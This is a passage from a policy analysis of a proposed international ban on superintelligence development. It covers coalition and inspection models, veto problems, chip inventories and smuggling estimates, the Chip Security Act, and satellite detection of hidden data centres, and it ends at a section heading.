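MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a wartime alliance is a better model for its proposed agreement than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people often use as a comparison. The treaty tries to keep a weapon that some states already have from spreading, while MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, superpowers included, from building something that nobody has yet. Rivals have joined forces against a common danger before. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Countries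 in such alliances also accept enormous costs. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States was spending more than 40% of its annual output on the war.

MIRI expects some powerful actors to find superintelligence so attractive that they "cannot be deterred". If so, the coalition has to make it impossible for them to succeed, because making success unprofitable would not stop them.

MIRI concedes that the danger from AI is less clear than an invading army and doesn't come from outside in the same way. A sceptic might answer that this is not a small gap, because the enemy could be one of the allies. Any member of an AI coalition with enough chips could build the forbidden system in secret, whereas no member of the alliance against Hitler could have secretly turned into Nazi Germany. Even in that alliance, the United States and Britain hid the atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union,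 which had spies in it. The alliance model explains why rivals might join a coalition and spend heavily on it, but not why its members would trust one another.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons by colluding to coerce some states, which was feasible only because most others complied voluntarily. This is some evidence that a coalition led by two great powers could police a few holdouts. It is weaker evidence that the two could police each other, since both superpowers kept their own nuclear weapons.

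### Working without every country

A country outside the agreement could build a dangerous AI system itself, host secret research for members, recruit their best scientists, or undercut their companies, which would then lobby against the agreement at home. Members would have to spend money monitoring even a harmless outsider. MIRI acknowledges these problems but thinks the agreement can work without every country, provided that those with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

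The coalition would have leverage over the chip supply chain through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and through high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies were members, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art chips. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses, while outsiders would face import bans on their AI services.

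Taiwan is a difficulty for a coalition that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to the one for Taiwan's nuclear sites. International inspectors visit those sites under an arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This form of coalition would need both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The coalition could therefore probably begin without most of the world's governments and would have some time to persuade them to join.

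### What inspection gives away

An inspector who can find a hidden training run will probably learn other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. A deal needs monitoring good enough to detect cheating, but what the monitors learn must not give their own side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

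In their model, one state decides whether to arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, a deal without inspections is possible if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the deal is worth to the two sides together, compared with having none. W is how much better off the cheater is once armed than if it had been caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the cheater stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the deal collapses because the other side catches the cheater or because its new weapons become obvious.

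Suppose λ is 10%, W is 100 and k is 2, so the temptation is 8. If the chance of detection is 20%, the deal has to be worth at least 28.6. If inspections raise that chance to 50%, the deal has to be worth only 14.5, so more deals become possible. But inspectors may pick out targets or recruit agents. This would worsen the inspected state's prospects in a war and give the inspecting state more to gain by breaking the deal and attacking.

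Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three different settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, even though it had nothing left to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

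Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a state has to reveal where its military bases are to show that it has not deployed a weapon there, and the bases may then become targets in a later war. A government that declares its data centres takes the same risk, perhaps more directly, since Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared sites partly to make them easier to disable if a member breaks the agreement.

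In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical US-China agreement to declare large training runs. Monitors checking that a run stayed below a threshold might ask about chip numbers, network traffic and the training work itself, and could then learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places AI computing somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

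If a project to build superintelligence had its own enormous site, it might be separate enough from the rest of the economy for inspectors to identify it without seeing much else. That seems much less likely for a run of 10^24 FLOP inside a commercial data centre.

Daley suggests designing monitoring so that it reveals whether a state complied and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced the extra information revealed in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a determined state. Daley also expects better data analysis to make prohibited runs easier to find, but also to make a laboratory's plans easier to infer from harmless-looking records, so the laboratory's government may release fewer of them.

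Technical progress won't settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors to verify.

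### When the suspect is a leading member

If American intelligence suspected that China was hiding a data centre, the United States could ask for an inspection under MIRI's draft. But China sits on the Council and could block both the inspection and a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could do the same if it were the suspect.

The veto is a problem mainly at undeclared sites, where a covert run is most likely to be. At declared sites, American and Chinese inspectors would already be present, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments.

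A refusal would be suspicious, but it could be weak evidence of guilt because innocent states also have reasons to keep inspectors out. Suppose the accuser initially sees a 10% chance that a state is guilty, and a guilty state would refuse inspection 90% of the time. If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 67%. If they refuse 40% of the time, it raises the chance to just 20%, which is a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

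The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. A larger AI council could adopt this rule, but it would not work on a council of two because nobody would be left to vote. States might not request inspections even under this rule, as none had ever requested such an inspection of another state under the convention by 2025.

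Without an inspection, the accuser could still act alone and then veto any finding that it had gone too far. So between the two leaders, the agreement ultimately depends on each one's threat to sabotage the other, as under MAIM, though each would know more about the other's declared sites.

Daley notes that if a big lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, a country that expects to win has no interest in giving its rival early warning. The leading country, which probably has the most to gain from a secret run, would be the hardest to persuade to accept monitoring, though its rival might welcome it.

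### Pressure from other countries

Middle powers, such as Japan, Britain and the larger EU members, have economic weight but little chance of winning the AI race. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. A middle power would then have to side with a superpower and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty.

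A follow-up to that paper proposes that middle powers form a coalition to pressure both superpowers. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Britain and Japan would together meet the output threshold, but they have under a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India or several other populous countries. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and software with outsiders, and increase the penalties, up to complete economic isolation, as a country crossed successive red lines. They would act together under rules set in advance, a precommitment that MIRI's draft lacks. Acting together would also spread any retaliation across the whole membership.

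The group's best leverage would come from the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms on which chip production depends. If those firms' governments joined, the group could seriously slow a superpower's next generation of data centres. But it could not take back the chips the superpower already had, so the threat would work slowly. A superpower that expected superintelligence within two to five years might accept the harm. The United States could also press members one at a time, offering each a good reason to leave. Supporters of the plan suggest heavy penalties for leaving, and argue that a government which expects to lose its independence even if AI goes well would be hard to win over with such offers. They accept that economic isolation might fail if a superpower thought total victory was close.

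Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the same countries should use their leverage in nearly the opposite way, by helping the United States and bargaining for a good position afterwards. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence, but that the United States needs its allies to beat China. This strategy looks tempting to any one government, but if Taiwan or the Netherlands adopted it, a coalition against both superpowers would lose its strongest means of pressure.

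Multi-sovereign deterrence is another idea for spreading enforcement among more countries. An international organisation would bring most frontier computing into a few secure facilities. Each participating state could monitor dangerous work and help halt it through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervene alone. States that lag behind in AI, such as France and Britain, would begin by forming an open coalition and announcing what would lead them to intervene.

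Once a superpower had put its chips in shared facilities, other countries would have far more power over it than any trade sanction could give them. Until then, they would have only persuasion, trade and the threat of intervention. Allowing many states to intervene makes it harder for one reluctant member to protect a cheater. It also makes action after a false alarm more likely, as the last row of the table shows, unless several states must authorize the action together.

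### Would frightened states cheat?

If the United States and China accepted strict limits, it would presumably be because both feared AI. Some supporters of an agreement conclude that neither would then want a covert project. Others reply that fear would also lead the two countries to set a stricter limit, and that each would still gain by slightly exceeding it, because the cheater would keep the whole advantage while everyone shared the danger.

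In a simple model of two rival countries, greater fear of AI lowers the capability each one wants but doesn't remove the temptation to exceed a shared limit. Suppose a system of capability x is worth 12x to its owner and sets the rival back by 6x. The danger it creates also harms each country by dx², where d measures how dangerous they think AI is. Counting both countries' interests, the best limit is x = 1.5/d. A country that considers only its own interests prefers x = 6/d, which is four times the limit however dangerous they think AI is.

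But the gain from cheating is 20.25/d, so it falls by nine-tenths if both governments come to think AI is ten times as dangerous. Governments also sometimes keep promises they would gain from breaking. So fear probably helps an agreement hold, though it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat.

A stricter limit also makes the monitors' job harder, since a cheater has fewer chips to hide. The danger may not grow as smoothly as in the model. Leaders might believe AI is safe up to some point and fatal beyond it. Scher and colleagues set their limits conservatively because nobody knows where that point is. This leaves a margin in which a confident government might think it could cheat safely.

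### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A body that can stop any large training run has a great deal of power. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an American or Chinese inspector could refuse permission for any member's run above 10^22 FLOP. The Council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations. A state would have to give up or disable its larger clusters before leaving.

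Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose shared control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting a powerful new authority now for protection that may not be needed for a long time. A Council of two governments is a fairly weak form of shared control, and adding members would make consensus harder to reach.

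The right to act alone could lead to war. The draft asks members not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a nuclear power that had just lost a data centre might do so anyway. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whether or not a treaty mentions it, so it is better to write down when force is acceptable and require it to end once the threat has gone. Clear rules could well prevent some misunderstandings, but they would help less in a dispute over whether the evidence was good enough, which is the dispute a covert run is most likely to cause.

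Mazarr doubts that such a threat would be believable between the United States and China, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Moving chips into fewer declared sites would shorten the list of targets, but it would not help the coalition reach a site it had not found.

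## Counting chips: how much computing power could go missing

A hidden site needs chips, so a coalition that can't find the site can still compare the number of chips factories have made with the number it can locate. If the count is right, the difference is the most chips that covert projects could have.

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies heavily on such an inventory. The plan is written as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development while each assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

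### From the factory to the data centre

The count would begin with the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC among the manufacturers. Inspectors from both countries would sit in the factories and record the serial number of every finished chip. They would also have to check the rejects, because a factory could write off working chips as defective.

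The makers could then sell only to licensed buyers. Under Plan A, factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspection, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Each chip's record would pass from one registered holder to the next. If 10,000 chips left a factory and 9,900 arrived at a data centre, someone would have to account for the other 100.

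As in MIRI's draft treaty, owners would move existing chips into declared data centres. This would leave fewer places where chips must be counted and simplify enforcement, since any large group of chips found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its owner says it is for.

Inspectors can check a declared site by examining a random sample of its chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing or fake. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that they notice nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only 0.1% are missing or fake, they need a sample of about 3,000 to keep that chance at 5%. But 0.1% of this site is still 100 chips, and a cheat who takes 100 from each of four sites has enough for a 90-day training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

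Inspectors would also have to verify the identity of each sampled chip, for instance by having it sign a message with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise, the operator could fill the racks with dummies. They would also need to seal the machines or visit several sites at once, so that the operator couldn't move the same chips from site to site ahead of them. Because sampling only tests the declaration, it cannot reveal chips that the operator never declared.

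A trusted server can also check a chip's location remotely. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's signing key and copies it to a device nearer the server. An offline chip can't reply, so the rules would have to treat a missing reply as grounds for a visit.

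This method suits export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. It is much less useful against a government that hides chips it is allowed to own, because it can't distinguish a declared data centre from an unmarked building fifty kilometres away. An agreement that includes China would therefore depend mostly on inspectors and records.

### Why old chips are harder to count

Inspectors can count new chips at the factory, but chips that have already been sold are harder to trace. The sales record for a chip sold in 2023 shows only the first buyer, who may since have resold it, moved it to a subsidiary or thrown it away. A claim that 500 chips were scrapped is hard to check years later. American and Taiwanese records also don't cover chips made in China, and the Chinese government could understate how many SMIC had made for Huawei before inspectors arrived.

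Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 were missing, and the two counts don't show where they went.

A small percentage error also becomes a large number of chips as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Suppose a first count always misses 1.5% of existing computing power, while inspectors at the factories miss only 0.1% of what is made afterwards. Ignoring chips that wear out, the results are:

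| When the count begins | World stock | Missing (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2025 | 22 million | 330,000 |
| The same count, by 2029 | 200 million | 508,000 |
| Only in 2029 | 200 million | 3,000,000 |

Starting the count early leaves only 0.25% of the stock unaccounted for by 2029, while starting late with the same methods leaves six times as much computing power missing. So there is reason to register new chips soon, even without a treaty ready, because chips registered now won't have to be found later.

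An inventory couldn't show that nobody was breaking a limit as low as MIRI's. A run at that limit would need about 320 H100s, which were only 0.0015% of the stock at the end of 2025, and no plausible inventory is that accurate. A count could still limit the total computing power available to a covert project, and this might keep the project well behind the frontier.

The inventory would not cover ordinary phones and computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all those in the world, and Astral Codex Ten argues that not even the Chinese government could secretly use that many. That seems right for a frontier model, but the argument is weaker for much smaller runs, or if production of consumer hardware grows enormously.

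### Chips smuggled to China

The best real-world evidence of how many chips people can smuggle past a government comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules ever since. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

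Its researchers estimated the number in two ways. The first looked at diversion, meaning how chips leave the legal supply chain. They added up allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, make up nearly nine-tenths of this. In the Supermicro case, the US Justice Department alleges that employees of the American server maker sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China.

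The researchers then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. Finally, they scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

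That guess matters more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 H100e from known cases actually reached China. If investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. If they detected 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they detected 80%, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI gives 10–80% as its 90% range in the main text and 10–60% in a note, and says it can't tell from the evidence which end is closer to the truth.

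The second approach estimated sales inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and vendors advertise. The researchers multiplied the estimated number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each one sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Part of this method came from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a total implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data were probably unreliable.

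The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the resale method 700,000. The researchers averaged the two, giving more weight to diversion. The similar results lend the estimate some support, but the methods aren't fully independent because several smuggling cases appear in both. Averaging also narrowed the interval, so the real uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, most of China's computing power would be smuggled. These shares leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100e. The median of 660,000 would be a little under a quarter of that. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown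 University's CSET, cites an estimate that over 450,000 physical chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Smuggling also grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, but many of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and much faster generation. A count of chips not weighted by computing power would have missed most of the increase.

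Later reports also point to large flows. ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026) relays a New York Times finding that Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company, supplied at least $5.6 billion worth of AI hardware to China through its renamed American subsidiary, Aivres, between April 2024 and February 2026. Adding all of this to Epoch AI's total could count some hardware twice, because Aivres also supplied Megaspeed. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified only 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. Shipping records can prove individual cases but evidently reveal only a small part of the trade.

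A newer technique looks for traces of the hardware in the finished model. Before training starts, software fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends on the type of chip. Will Depue, an American researcher, claims that some of this pattern survives training. According to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*, he found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, and his method was right about all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. This suggests that the companies had access to Blackwells, but they may have rented them outside China. A covert project could avoid the test by not releasing its weights.

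### What smuggling says about an agreement

Epoch AI's estimate is strong evidence that weakly enforced export controls let many chips through. Chips worth billions of dollars appear to have passed through a handful of intermediaries, and investigators often found out only afterwards. A coalition that tried to keep chips from an unwilling country by checking buyers' paperwork should expect to lose track of hundreds of thousands of them.

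The estimate is much less informative about an agreement with inspections on both sides. American officials had no right to count chips in China, and the Chinese government had no reason to help them. Under Plan A, China would have to declare its chips and let Americans check. Many of the smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, where a visiting inspector could see them even though American customs officers can't. A company that bought them to serve customers might be glad to declare them in return for an amnesty.

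On the other hand, the smugglers were mostly businesses, which had to advertise to find buyers. A government building a secret reserve wouldn't need to advertise, and it could take chips from its own state companies, forge customs records and imprison anyone who talked. So mutual inspection should reveal a large part of the smuggled stock, but it would also face a more capable opponent than investigators have faced so far.

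### Trackers and the Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. These trackers can help investigators expose smuggling routes, but they were never meant to count every chip, and smugglers who know about them can look for them and remove them.

The Chip Security Act would go further. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's legislative record, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) shows that by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final text, according to unnamed sources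 cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but the measure seemed likely to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or counting advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it leaves the method open. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that under the March text, periodic audits at the buyer's site would be enough, with no location signal from the chip. Rehman has no legal training, but the text does list such audits as one of the options. A buyer can prepare for predictable audits. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

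The practicality of tracking has been disputed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account, but its later actions support him. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced around the beginning of December that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where processors are.

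For a future coalition, the act's main value would be a better record of chips exported from now on. It wouldn't cover chips inside the United States, which China would want to count, or those that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. The records would belong to the American government, so China would need an independent way to check them.

### How much China could hide under a deal

AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power from a serious inventory without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China hides them competently and the United States enforces Plan A competently. It puts an 80% probability on this range. With a world stock of 200 million H100e, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

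One account puts the median at about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and another puts it at 1.5 million H100e. With a world stock of 200 million H100e, 0.5% is only 1 million. The two figures match if the stock has reached 300 million when the deal begins, which is possible because it grows quickly in the scenario. The 1.5 million figure also does not account for the chance that the United States finds the project, and one branch of the scenario gives the covert project only about 500,000. All of these figures fall within the range, so they probably reflect different dates and assumptions more than a real disagreement.

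Astral Codex Ten says that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly more than the top of AI Futures Project's range, so 98.5% is close to a bad case for the inspectors. The post then says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. This is a much stronger claim, because AI Futures Project's estimate is a share of the world's computing power. On Epoch AI's figures, China had about 9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding about 15% of China's.

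A podcast summary of the plan by Rodriguez and Cox says that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. That figure describes where the chips are now, not how many a determined government could move before inspectors arrived.

These estimates are informed guesses, since nobody has tried such an inventory. The AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The assumed one-year head start is particularly easy to question, because a government that expected a deal could begin earlier.

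Smuggling has also given China something of a head start. If a deal had begun at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would have been 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of AI Futures Project's range. To get the hidden share down to 1.4%, inspectors would have had to find at least half of those chips, even if China had hidden no others. By 2029, the same chips would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million H100e. The share would fall only because the rest of the world had built more chips, and a project that still had all 660,000 would be as large as before.

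## Finding hidden data centres and hidden use of known ones

An inventory gives a coalition a rough count of missing chips, but not their locations. It also doesn't show what the listed chips are computing, so an inspector could check every serial number in a building and still miss an illegal training run there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), starts with operators declaring their large data centres and the large jobs they run there. The coalition then has to check that the declared jobs match their descriptions, that the declared sites aren't running anything else, and that there are no undeclared sites.

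A cheater has to get past only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest. If a coalition would catch 95% of false reports, 90% of unreported jobs at known sites and 40% of hidden sites, a careful cheater faces about a 40% risk of being caught, and catching 99% of false reports would not change that. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their scheme isn't designed to catch a run on 320 H100s, which is enough to reach MIRI's limit.

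### Checking reported jobs

An operator might claim to be running a weather simulation while training a language model, or report only a tenth of the operations it used. It might also describe a run accurately and hope nobody notices that the run breaks a rule.

Inspectors can test a developer's report of a training run by repeating parts of the run. They pick a few stretches at random, start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, and run the developer's code and data on chips they trust. If the report is true, they should arrive at roughly the weights the developer recorded. Repeating 1% of the run takes about 1% of the original computing. Inspectors can also test the finished model for abilities that the agreement forbids. The main weakness is that a developer may be able to fabricate a training history that passes, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to detect this.

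Baker and colleagues leave the frequency of these checks to the agreement. A training run may take 90 days or less, so an annual audit could easily expose a lie only after the model was finished.

The checks also require access to code and weights, which no government would willingly hand to a rival. One solution is to run the checks in a small data centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side supplies and operates the chips, while the inspected side controls the doors and cables. The inspected side lets out only a short result, such as pass or fail.

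Chips could also sign a record of the code and data they used. This would be the most precise evidence, but both sides would have to trust the chips' built-in security features, and they have little reason to. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in these features of its own and AMD's products. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

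### Looking for unreported jobs at known sites

At a declared site, sensors can continuously measure the chips' electricity use, which inspectors compare with what the reported jobs should need. If the operator is also running a secret job, the reported jobs may seem suspiciously slow, the chips may use too much power, or their power use may rise and fall in a pattern that doesn't fit those jobs.

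Inspectors could also attach devices to the network that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, then check the sample against the reported jobs. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips, and the operator would have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key.

Sensors outside a chip can only estimate what it is doing, and a small error can hide a lot of computing. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the sensors could miss 2% of its computing. That 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which could perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or six times the amount at which MIRI would ban training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with such thresholds, and two of them ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. The same error would hardly matter under those two, because the hidden computing would be less than 1% of the limit.

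Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and set up a shared data centre that both sides trust. Precise measurements might need a sensor or network device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

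A cruder option for a coalition in a hurry is to switch off any chips whose use it can't verify. Inspectors can confirm that a rack is drawing no power without learning anything about its owner's models. But switching them off would also stop a lot of harmless work, and governments would be more reluctant to sign an agreement.

### What satellites can see

A search for unreported sites would probably begin with satellites, because a coalition can photograph a country from space without its permission. Amateurs and research groups already search this way for sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers look for the large chillers that keep the chips from overheating, then compare the images with building permits and hardware specifications. They use the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the site produces, and therefore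 how much electricity it uses and roughly how many chips it holds.

Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power of any site in the Epoch AI database, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, and its computing equipment draws 946 megawatts. Outsiders don't always need expensive images to study such sites. Epoch AI measured the land area of three very large campuses using free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph most land about every five days.

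Efforts to track data centres have gaps even when owners aren't hiding anything. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warned that many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. It also said that even a perfect analysis of a building might not reveal who was using it, because AI companies rent computing power and sometimes keep the arrangements secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse satellite images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately.

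The sites that Epoch AI had identified held about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A full search could find more, since Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. But Epoch AI also had permit applications and documents that the owners had published about their buildings, which a coalition couldn't count on having.

### How large a hidden site would look

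An H100 on its own draws 0.7 kilowatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the figure at about 1.5 kilowatts with the rest of the server and the network included. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, and Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table's range runs from 0.85 to 1.5 kilowatts, and cooling would add to both figures.

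| Size (H100e) | Electricity (MW) | Cooling equipment | Ordinary sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09–0.15 | Nothing unusual; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Mid-size offices and shops |
| 1,000 | 0.85–1.5 | Air-cooled units like those on hotels | Hospitals |
| 10,000 | 8.5–15 | Large chillers or cooling towers on a fairly small building | Factories and ordinary data centres |
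| 100,000 | 85–150 | Many large chillers or towers | Steelworks with electric furnaces |
| 500,000 | 425–750 | Very large arrays of them | Large aluminium smelters |

Like AI data centres, cryptocurrency mines are buildings full of computers that run day and night. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The average mine has a capacity of 75 megawatts, enough to power 50,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest reach 500 megawatts.

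Cooling equipment is the best clue to a hidden data centre with 10,000 H100e. Such a data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and a row of cooling towers stands out on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment of a data centre with 1,000 H100e looks ordinary.

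Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts but may fail below that. They rely on a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence of a limit, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may have better tools. But small sites also need less cooling equipment, which is an independent reason to expect them to be harder to find.

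Infrared images can help find hidden data centres, because a building full of busy chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a coalition could have ordinary and infrared satellite monitoring working in less than a year. They doubt, however, that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other kind. The coalition could therefore use satellites to list suspicious buildings, but it would still have to find out what is inside them.

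Electricity records might narrow the list of possible sites, since most businesses use much less power at night and data centres don't. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, and the records belong to utilities that a cheating government could control. A site with its own generators might not appear in them.

### When somebody is hiding the site

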